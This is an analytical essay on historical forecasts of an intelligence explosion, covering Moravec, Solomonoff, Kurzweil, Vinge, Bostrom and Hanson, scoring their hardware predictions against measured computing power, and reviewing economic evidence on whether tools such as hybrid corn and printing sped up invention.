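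X can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and X becomes infinite even if every round adds the same small amount. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, so X is still finite at any given date. Whether X becomes infinite therefore depends more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one adds.

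Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could cut the length of each round to zero. An AI can revise the software around itself in seconds, but only so many times before it needs a better underlying model. Training that model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. So Ord thinks the normal case is super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite, although in the continuous equations this happens only in a narrow range of conditions between the other outcomes.

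He sketches one possible course for an intelligence explosion. Suppose each round improves the machines by 10% and at first takes a year. As AIs take over the work and the round shrinks to a month, the yearly improvement rises from 10% to about 214%, and growth during this stage is super-exponential. If rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues exponentially at the new rate until the machines approach some limit. The difference between this and a curve headed for infinity might not matter much to people living through the change.

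His point also means that accelerating growth in a measure of AI doesn't show that the measure is heading for an infinite value. If it rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure is still finite at every date.

### Where the exponent comes from

Hanson (1999) criticised Moravec's approach in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message in an online discussion. He wrote that anyone can write down equations with or without infinities. He thought Moravec was in effect trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research, and that the best guide to the future was whichever equations had best explained economic growth over the past few thousand years. Michael Kremer's model of population and technology is one attempt to find such an equation.

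Hanson also said that economists usually expect diminishing returns to each input on its own but allow increasing returns to all of them together. Suppose output depends on equipment and researchers, each with an exponent of 0.6. Doubling only the equipment multiplies output by about 1.5. Doubling both multiplies it by about 2.3, because the exponents add up to 1.2. He thought the key question about a new technology is whether it lets one more input grow along with the rest, and so pushes the sum of the exponents above 1.

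Ord describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI does this. In Jones's theory, progress in the efficiency of AI software, X, depends on the number of researchers raised to the power λ, multiplied by X^(1−β), where β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, φ is 1 − β, which is below 1. If AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so φ rises to 1 + λ − β.

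At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, φ is 0.5 with human researchers and 1.1 with AI researchers. If β is 0.7, φ is 0.3 with human researchers and 0.9 with AI researchers, and growth never becomes explosive. So past growth under human researchers may be a poor guide to growth under AI researchers, as Yudkowsky argued. But Hanson is right that someone still has to estimate λ and β, and past research is the obvious place to start.

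An exponent is hard to measure because its value depends on the scale. A chess program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale. Ord points out that because this scale is logarithmic, the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially over the same years. Its progress therefore corresponds to φ = 0 when measured in Elo points and φ = 1 when measured in odds. Changing the scale in this way can't create or remove an infinity as long as neither scale has an upper limit.

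Some infinities are harmless for a related reason. If an AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100%, and it may be no better at anything else.

None of these authors measured the exponent for the growth of knowledge. Solomonoff's 2 follows from his assumption that halving the cost of computing would never take more research than before. Moravec tried several values to compare their effects. Kurzweil had a century of data on computer speed, but he assumed the link between speed and knowledge, and rejected exponents above 1 partly because he disliked the result. If knowledge is now growing by 2% a year, in a century it could be four times as large, seven times as large, or past the point where the equation gives a finite value, depending on how strongly existing knowledge speeds up new discoveries.

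## Forecasts from 1983 to 2001 and what became of them

In 1983 Vinge wrote only that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. By 2001 several writers had named specific years for machine intelligence, and most of them had started from the progress of computer hardware. Forecasters had price records for computing going back to 1900, but they could not get a date from equations whose exponent nobody had measured.

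### Turning the price of computing into a date

The usual method was to estimate how much computing a human brain does, then extend the price curve until an affordable computer could do as much. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did a similar job:

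1. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it takes a billion instructions a second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second to match the brain.

Personal computers in 1997 ran about 100 million instructions a second. By Moravec's estimate, they had to become a million times as fast to match the human brain, which takes 20 doublings. They would reach that speed in 2017 if it doubled every year, or in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and Moravec settled on the 2020s. He based his forecast on a computer priced at $1,000 because he thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person.

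Even a large error in the brain estimate changes the date only slightly. Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), counted connections between groups of brain cells and got a figure a hundred times higher. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so it delays the date by seven to ten years.

Moravec's own dates had moved much further. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained that in 1974 he had estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second, and thought a project the size of the Apollo moon programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about 20 years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by 2020 or 2030.

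Ten years later his target was ten times as much computing for a tenth of the price. That was a hundred times harder to reach, but the date hardly changed, because by then computers seemed to be doubling in power every year instead of every two.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. He based his upper estimate, 10¹⁷ operations a second, on the number of signals passing between individual brain cells. Extending the trend in the speed of the fastest supercomputers, he predicted that they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He also guessed that neuroscientists might have an adequate understanding of the brain's learning methods by about 2012.

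Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to present the case for it, and that he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. Vinge also described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. That gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same window as Vinge's. A minority thought that single brain cells might do far more than people assumed, which could leave computers short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap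 would take another 50 years at one doubling every 18 months.

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020. In his 2001 essay, he moved the date to about 2023 and predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains together by about 2049.

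Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used economic data to estimate the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, adjusted for how much of the return investors keep. By his figures, this share rose from 13% in 1750 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. In his model, growth can become explosive as the share approaches 100%, which it would do around 2150 if the trend continued. He called this outcome possible but not obvious.

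The table below adds Good's expectation from 1965 and Solomonoff's forecast.

| Forecast | What the forecaster extended | Where the feedback enters | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No measured trend | After the first ultraintelligent machine | Such a machine by 2000, more likely than not |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Price of computing, halving every four years | In the last stage, which it shortens | About 2036 |
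| Moravec, 1988 | Price of computing | Not used for the date | Brain-equivalent computer for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Progress in hardware | After greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Price of computing, with shorter doubling times | Partly inside the trend | Brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Speed of supercomputers | After human-level AI | Hardware 2004 to 2024, superhuman AI possibly by 2033 |
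| Hanson, 1998 | Share of capital that makes more capital | Throughout the economy | Explosive growth around 2150 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Price of computing | Inside the trend | Brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 by about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Price of computing since 1900 | Inside the trend | The same by about 2023 |

### Whether feedback sets the date

Vinge, Good and Bostrom used the feedback to describe what would happen after a machine cleverer than people was built. Vinge's reason for naming 2030 didn't depend on how strong he thought the feedback was. A machine slightly cleverer than people could arrive by 2030 without causing a runaway if the feedback is weak, and the feedback might still be strong if the machine arrives later.

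In Solomonoff's forecast, the feedback determines the length of the last stage. He put the hardware for one brain-equivalent machine at $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match all the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halves every four years, 10,000 machines cost about $100 million in 2025, after ten halvings. His equations start from that price, with $10 million a year to spend, and reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

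This date depends heavily on the feedback. If the machines contributed nothing to computer science and the price kept halving every four years, the combined capacity of people and machines would take about 30 years, instead of 11, to reach a hundred times that of the original community at $10 million a year. That would move the date to about 2055. Solomonoff thought a hundredfold increase would be like receiving a century of discoveries, from relativity to the computer, in a single year.

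The date of 2036 also assumes that the software is ready in time. Solomonoff thought the critical step was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 2 to 25 years, or 50 at most. He expected machines that could improve themselves and read English 5 to 10 years after that, and human-level problem solving in fields such as mathematics a few years later. If "a few" means three, his likelier range for the theory would bring human-level machines between 1995 and 2023, early enough for the 2036 date to hold. If the theory took the full 50 years, hardware would be cheap enough before the software was ready.

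Moravec's dates depend on hardware, but he saw some feedback in the hardware trend, with computers helping engineers design newer computers. During the 1980s, engineers replaced drafting boards with computer workstations and automated more of the steps in designing a chip. The time to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months. If better computers caused part of that speedup, the price curve already reflects some of this feedback, just as Lenz's aircraft curves reflected the help engineers got from wind tunnels.

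Kurzweil used this feedback to explain the whole curve, but he got the dates by fitting a formula to 49 calculating machines and computers. Someone who rejected his explanation could use the same formula and still get 2023. If he is right, better tools and growing budgets should keep shortening the doubling time, so a lengthening doubling time would be evidence against his explanation.

In Hanson's model the feedback is ordinary reinvestment, in which capital produces more capital. This feedback operates in every century, and the date comes from extending the trend in savings. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) he announced another forecast, based on the jumps in growth between hunting, farming and industrial economies. It put a "singularity" in the twenty-first century, which was quite different from the date he got from savings.

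### Whether AI keeps pace with hardware

A forecast of when hardware will be powerful enough can be used to predict when machines will be intelligent only if the software is ready at about the same time, as Moravec thought it would be. He argued that AI had stagnated for decades because researchers' computers were stuck at about a million instructions a second, and that robots began to drive long distances and programs began to understand speech as soon as researchers got faster machines.

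Hanson objected that Moravec had picked his examples from chess, vision and speech, where everyone agreed that computing power was the limit. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought the limit was programs' lack of knowledge. He also asked whether Moravec would approve of giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, since that would give those who remained more computing power.

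Moravec replied with a model in which 1,000 researchers each have an ordinary workstation, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs a million times the power of the first workstation. The researchers succeed in year 20. If their employer fires all but ten and buys supercomputers for those who remain, the ten have enough computing power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough attempts in that time. He conceded that other bottlenecks would matter in such extreme cases but maintained that, under the conditions of the time, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

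Hanson pointed out that the model still did not specify how many attempts AI needed or how much each would cost. If extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day. Nobody believed this was the best plan, so the amount of research had to matter as well as the price of hardware, and the price curve contains no information about the amount of research.

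### How the idea spread among forecasters

Vinge presented his 1993 paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March and published a slightly changed version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. The paper quoted Good's argument and Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, and many later readers may have learned of them from it.

Much of the discussion moved to the Extropians, an email list for people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology. In a March 1998 message headed *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), Bostrom told its members about the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which contained Moravec's paper. Hanson's paper on economic growth appeared in the same journal that June.

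Hanson then organised a debate about Vinge's idea. According to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), he invited 34 people to write comments and 13 did. The list of invitees in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* includes Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, but not Solomonoff or Kurzweil. For two weeks in September, anyone could argue with Vinge and the commentators on the Extropians mailing list.

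Hanson first interpreted Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. Even if that was true, Hanson wrote, Vinge would have to say how much faster progress becomes for a given gain in processor speed before anyone could accept the timing he forecast.

Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress people would understand less well than past advances. In this, his shortest statement of the singularity, he left out the feedback that would make each step take less time than the last, although many of his readers thought of it as the main point.

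During the debate, Hanson said an essay by Yudkowsky was the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky expected computers to match human brains around 2035 if progress continued at its old rate, and expected the feedback to begin after that. In a later exchange, Hanson complained that supporters of a singularity had neither made clear what it was nor given a coherent argument for it, though he said he did not deny that it would happen.

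In February 1999 Moravec put Vinge's idea into equations, which he discussed with Vinge and Kurzweil. Kurzweil's bestselling books then brought the idea to a much larger audience. In June 2002 he and Vinge answered questions from science fiction fans in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, an online event produced with two science fiction magazines. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, named Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil among the people who had shaped his thinking.

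Solomonoff got much less attention. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), his widow, Grace Solomonoff, describes his "infinity point" as an early version of the singularity that Kurzweil later popularized. This is a fair claim to priority, since his 1985 paper contains both a feedback equation and a date.

Many of the forecast dates fall between 2020 and 2036, but several of the forecasts are connected. Bostrom borrowed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Vinge reported that participants in a workshop had largely accepted Moravec's timing, and Kurzweil plotted much the same history of computers as Moravec. Their agreement is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Solomonoff seems to have worked separately, but he used very different numbers.

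### Computing power forecast and measured

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to score. The table's supercomputer figures come from the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by how fast they solve a standard set of equations.

| Forecast | Calculations a second | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's lower estimate, supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Kurzweil's brain estimate, supercomputer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2010 | 2013 |
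| Bostrom's upper estimate, supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec's brain estimate, for $1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Nearly, in 2022 |
| Kurzweil's brain estimate, for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2023 | Not yet |

Bostrom's forecasts held up well, although in 2000 he thought hardware was running ahead of schedule. IBM was then planning a computer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second in about 2005. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that Blue Gene/L had reached about a quarter of that speed. This was more than Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, but Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

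Both $1,000 forecasts can be checked against the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in October 2022 at $1,599, or roughly $900 in 1998 dollars. It does about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second, close to Moravec's 100 trillion. The comparison favors the forecasts, because a graphics card is not a complete computer and reaches this speed only when it can do thousands of calculations at once.

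Kurzweil assumed the simpler calculations that imitate connections between brain cells. Eight-bit numbers suit that purpose, and the same card can do about 660 trillion calculations a second with them, about a thirtieth of his figure.

Kurzweil's miss was larger than his brain estimate alone would explain, because computing became cheaper more slowly than he expected. His fitted formula makes computing power per dollar double every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months by 2023. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that it doubled about every two and a half years. That rate gives a 64-fold gain over 15 years, while Kurzweil's formula gives about 26,000-fold.

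This result is evidence about the feedback as well as the hardware trend. Chip designers had better computers every year and their companies spent more on research, so both causes in Kurzweil's explanation were still present. Yet the doubling time got longer, when his explanation implied that it would keep shrinking. Progress might have been much slower without better design tools, but they did not help enough to outweigh whatever was making further progress harder.

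Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s if engineers could not automate hardware design. The speed of individual processors did stop rising quickly at about that time, but engineers put more processors on each chip, and total processing power kept growing. This is some evidence that better computers were helping engineers design better chips, but not that this effect was getting stronger.

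Solomonoff's price forecast succeeded because two errors cancelled out. By Moravec's account, a workstation that did a million operations a second cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. At $20,000 each, Solomonoff's $10 million would have bought 500 of them, or half a billion operations a second, 1/200,000 of Moravec's later estimate for the brain. But computing became far cheaper than Solomonoff assumed. A dollar spent on the 2022 graphics card bought about a billion times as many calculations as a dollar spent on the workstation. Had prices halved every four years, as he expected, it would have bought only about 600 times as many. If Moravec is right about the brain, a brain-equivalent machine cost less than the $10,000 Solomonoff had predicted for 2025.

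### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contains long lists of predictions about daily life, including one that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text to computers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. He rated 17 partly correct and three wrong.

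Independent raters were much less generous. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, and their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers rated. In more than half of their verdicts, they judged the statement plainly false.

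The gap between 86% and about half depends partly on how strictly people read vague wording, and on whether they count a device once it exists or only once it is common. The volunteers came from an online community interested in AI, so they were probably not hostile to the subject. Half right is a respectable score for detailed ten-year forecasts. Kurzweil had said in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that his 1980s predictions "weren't perfect, but were a pretty good road map", and that description reasonably fits the 2009 list too.

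These predictions were mostly about products, so they mainly test whether Kurzweil could judge how quickly cheaper computing would change what people buy. But his errors also show that he expected more acceleration than people got. If he had expected too little, things should have happened sooner than he predicted. Instead, when a prediction failed, it was usually because something had not happened yet, and he did worse over 20 years than over ten.

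### The dates for machine intelligence in late 2026

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody had built one by then. He had no measured trend to extend, and his argument was about what such a machine would do, so his wrong date is little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would follow from building one.

Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030, a little over four years from now. As of October 2026, AI systems write programs, beat most people at many written tests and do part of the work of AI research. No one has shown that a machine surpasses people in all intellectual activities, as Good's definition requires. Vinge's definition is looser, so some people may decide that he was right before everyone agrees on what would count. A correct forecast would be a success for his reading of the hardware trend, because he did not use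 the feedback to choose the years.

Two older forecasts about machine reading came close. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of this century. Solomonoff's more likely ranges for a machine that could absorb almost any English text fell between 1992 and 2020. Language models began to do this convincingly in the early 2020s, so both forecasts were a little early. Solomonoff had also argued that a machine would have to learn English from examples because programmers could never write down all its nuances. Engineers did succeed by having machines learn from examples, but without the kind of general theory of problem solving that he considered the critical step.

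The history of language models partly supports Moravec's side of his argument with Hanson, since much of the models' progress came from using far more computing power and data. Moravec had also predicted that large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside robots, would learn from huge collections of examples, and that companies would then copy the results into many smaller machines. But he wrongly expected that nobody would spend supercomputer money on imitating human abilities. Companies were spending it long before a $1,000 computer could run the largest models.

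Solomonoff's last stage has not begun in the form he described, because it requires machines that can replace whole computer scientists. He assumed spending of $10 million a year, while technology companies now spend well over $100 billion a year on AI hardware. If his 10,000 machines cost $100 million and $100 billion a year went into buying more, his equations would reach infinity in about two months. This has not happened, so either today's machines still can't do an essential part of a computer scientist's work, or research does not make computing cheaper as readily as he assumed. His forecast date of 2036 cannot show which explanation is right until machines can do the whole job.

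In his January 2001 essay, Kurzweil made a broader forecast that is due now. He wrote that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, within 25 years. A steady doubling every ten years would give about 67 years' worth by 2026, and a full century's worth would take about 30 years. There is no agreed unit for progress across all fields, so nobody can check the total directly.

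Kurzweil did give one example that people can check. A Nobel Prize-winning biologist had said that self-replicating nanotechnology, molecular-scale machines that build copies of themselves, was a hundred years away. Edge published Kurzweil's reply that this was a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but that acceleration would reduce it to 25 years. About 25 years later, nobody has built general-purpose machines of this kind, so the biologist's estimate looks better so far. One example is weak evidence, because the task may be harder than either man thought. But unlike the supercomputer forecasts, it tests whether faster computers speed up work in a distant field.

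## Whether past thinking tools sped up progress

Older inventions allow a much longer test than the 25 years since Kurzweil's essay. Economists have studied a few past tools closely enough to partly check whether those tools increased invention, helped many fields and led to better tools. But the economists measured things that are easier to count than inventions, such as acres of corn or the populations of cities.

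### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn in two stages. They first fertilise corn plants with the plants' own pollen for four or more years and keep the best, which gives them uniform but weak "inbred lines". Then they cross two unrelated lines. The offspring regain the lost vigour, and some yield more than ordinary corn. G. H. Shull suggested this in 1908, but the seed was expensive because it had to grow on the weak inbred plants. Donald Jones solved this problem in 1918 by crossing two of these hybrids.

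In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) called the crop the invention of "a method of inventing" because no single hybrid could serve the whole country. A variety bred for Iowa might fail in Georgia, where the growing season and pests differ, so breeders had to apply the method again in each region.

He took the share of corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

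P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling where it levels off, b is how fast it rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. An area takes 4.4/b years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The table shows four of the states.

| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
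| Kentucky | 1940 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Jones did his work in Connecticut, but the seed business took off in the Midwest, where companies could sell the most seed per mile travelled. Farmers also switched faster where they had more to gain. The size of their cornfields and the yield they could expect accounted for 57% to 69% of the variation in how fast they switched.

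Hybrid corn is good evidence that a method can produce a stream of new products. In one Iowa district, the number of seed producers entering the official yield trials rose from five in 1935 to 50 in 1941. But nobody measured how many good varieties a breeder produced per year with and without the method, which is the comparison needed to show that it raised inventive output. Breeders also got more money from 1925, when a federal programme began paying for breeding at several experiment stations and let them exchange inbred lines freely. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* argues that research on every other way of breeding corn was in effect abandoned, so it is hard to know what the older methods would have achieved with the same support.

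There is less evidence from outside plant breeding. Evenson and Kislev (2005) applied Griliches's idea to the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution, which also came from plant breeding. Darby and Zucker, in *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*, compared hybrid corn with recombinant DNA, which made modern biotechnology possible, and with the scanning probe microscope, which did the same for nanotechnology. These are convincing examples of methods that opened up a field, but they are all successes. A fair test would also include methods that looked just as promising but failed.

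Hybrid corn did not clearly lead to further methods of inventing. Jones's double cross improved on Shull's method, but it came before the boom and made the boom possible. The extra corn fed animals and people, and it helped the next generation of breeders only indirectly, if at all.

### Cities with and without printing presses

Printing is a better test of whether gains spread, because people in any trade can use books. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds. But economists had found no effect of printing on national income or productivity when Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for one in the growth of cities.

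He identified 205 European cities that had a press by 1500. In the century before, they had grown no faster than similar cities. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew 60% faster, according to his headline estimate. His methods put the difference at between 20 and 78 percentage points. If a city of 10,000 people without a press grew to 12,000, a similar city with one would have grown to between 14,000 and 19,800.

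Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper. To check this, Dittmar compared cities by their distance from Mainz. Printing was a trade secret. The metal for the type needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody published the instructions until 1540. Most early printers had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle, and they reached cities near Mainz sooner than distant ones. Cities nearer Mainz grew faster after 1500, though distance had no significant connection with growth before then. When he repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, he found no significant effect.

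Dittmar's study is unusually careful evidence that a thinking tool had benefits outside its own trade. It is less clear that those benefits were inventions, because his explanation is mainly commercial. Presses printed hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which taught people to convert currencies and calculate interest. In his data, the advantage of an early press was very large in ports, where merchants could use these skills most, and small and statistically insignificant elsewhere. Only 16 of the ports he compared had an early press. He thought printing probably did less to spread industrial techniques, because skilled workers carried these with them when they moved.

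Cities in this period grew by attracting migrants, so some of the growth may have come at the expense of other places. Dittmar calculated that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of all city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that presses did not slow growth in cities without them. If they did, the estimate is too high, and the lack of any effect on whole countries would be less puzzling.

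Printing's effect on later thinking tools looks mixed. Printing hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, so presses did not soon lead to better presses, but they did spread other tools. The book in which Luca Pacioli posed his gambling problem also contained the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping, which let merchants check their accounts for errors. If such tools had set off a strong feedback loop, the early printing cities should have kept pulling further ahead, unless other cities soon caught up by getting presses too. Among the cities that Dittmar could follow over the whole period, the early printing cities had a statistically clear growth advantage only in the sixteenth century. Religious wars, which printed pamphlets had helped to stir up, later ruined many printing cities in Germany.

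### Larger networks of minds

Printing may have sped up progress mostly by connecting people. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that such connections explain human cleverness better than the power of individual brains. They call a community that shares ideas a "collective brain". Larger and better connected communities innovate faster, and some of their inventions, such as counting systems and fractions, make each member better at solving problems. A child who has learned fractions can divide an inheritance that a clever adult in a society without fractions would have struggled to divide.

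Their account contains all the parts of the feedback loop. It also requires that enough people know a thinking tool, because otherwise the tool can disappear. Suppose one learner in a thousand improves on the teacher and the rest do slightly worse. Among 4,000 learners, about four will improve the skill, but among 400 there is only a one in three chance that anyone will, and the skill will probably decay.

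Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes how Henrich used a model like this in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools in the eighteenth century than their ancestors had brought from Australia. He concluded that the island's population, about 4,000 at the time, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. This fits the evidence, but the islanders may also have given up tools they no longer needed.

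Modern records provide broader evidence. Henrich and Muthukrishna report a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, especially if their residents had more varied surnames, which the researchers took as a sign of varied backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Inventive people may move to such places, so this pattern alone can't show that the places made them inventive. The researchers also studied immigration that depended on accidents such as famines and the routes of railways.

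A tool that spreads ideas faster could sometimes slow invention, because if everyone copies the same early solution, nobody develops the alternatives. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but electric cars largely vanished for a century after Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

These findings support the claim that networks make people more inventive. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the loop, because the patent study did not test whether people in larger networks also had better thinking tools or whether those tools caused the extra patents.

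### Growth in jumps

If past thinking tools had a large combined effect, it should be visible in the growth of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode |
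|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 144 times as fast |

The 6.3-year doubling time comes from the fitted curve, and nobody has observed world output growing that fast. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the difference by treating the present as the middle of a slow transition, in which the older mode of growth still lowers the average. When two modes contribute equally, his formula gives the average of their growth rates, so the world economy should have been growing by more than 5% a year in 2020. It has grown by roughly 3% a year in the 2020s, which suggests that 6.3 years is too short.

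The hunting figure rests on very little data. Hanson had two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling every 222,000 years. If the first estimate were 50,000 instead, the doubling time would be about 376,000 years.

Hanson later credited each jump to a meta-innovation, by which he meant a better way to try out and spread new things. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the first farmers were better at improving than their immediate ancestors, but not much better at getting food. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he argued that one final step probably set off each jump, perhaps after several others had prepared the way. His reason was that each changeover took less time than output had previously taken to double.

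That is a loose test. Before farming, output took 224,000 years to double, so the change to farming could last 10,000 years and still count as short. In that time, people in several parts of the world domesticated different plants and animals, built villages and learned to store grain. The change to industry had to fit into about 900 years, which leaves room for printing, scientific societies and the steam engine. Hanson's curves are reasonable evidence that growth sped up greatly at least twice, but they can't show whether one invention or many caused each change.

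In his 1998 paper, Hanson found a hint that a thinking tool caused the latest jump in economic growth. The number of scientific journals, as counted by Price, was already doubling about every 15 years around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. So the faster growth could have begun in a small network of specialists and then spread to the whole economy. Hanson called this evidence weak, and it is, because many small new activities grow faster than the economy around them.

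### More people instead of better tools

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the same acceleration without assuming any improvement in how people think. In his model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, whatever century they live in. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and each one helps more people because everyone can use it.

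The model has three steps:

1. Output is Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α (alpha) is less than 1 because land is limited.
2. People have more children whenever income rises above a fixed level, so better technology soon leads to a larger population at the old income. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.
3. Technology grows at the rate gp, where g is each person's inventiveness. The population therefore grows at the rate gp/(1 − α), or 3gp.

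If the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. This is growth with an exponent of 2, as in Solomonoff's equations, except that the feedback works through food and children.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. The table gives a few of them.

| Year | World population | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
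| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 million | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 million | 1.8% |

Growth rose with population over most of this time, though the fit is rough. His figures also allow a simple check on thinking tools. If writing, printing and science had made each person ten times as inventive, growth per billion people should have risen about tenfold. It was about 0.3% a year in AD 1, 0.6% in 1500 and 0.5% in 1900, which suggests that the tools did not raise inventiveness nearly that much. The check is approximate because by 1900 people were taking part of their gains as higher incomes rather than more children. The tools may also have helped a great deal, with their effect offset as inventions became harder to find.

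Kremer's other test used regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. Collins's *More people, more ideas* quotes his ranking of these regions by their technology around 1500. The Old World, with the most land, came first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The last people on tiny Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer's model predicts this order, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

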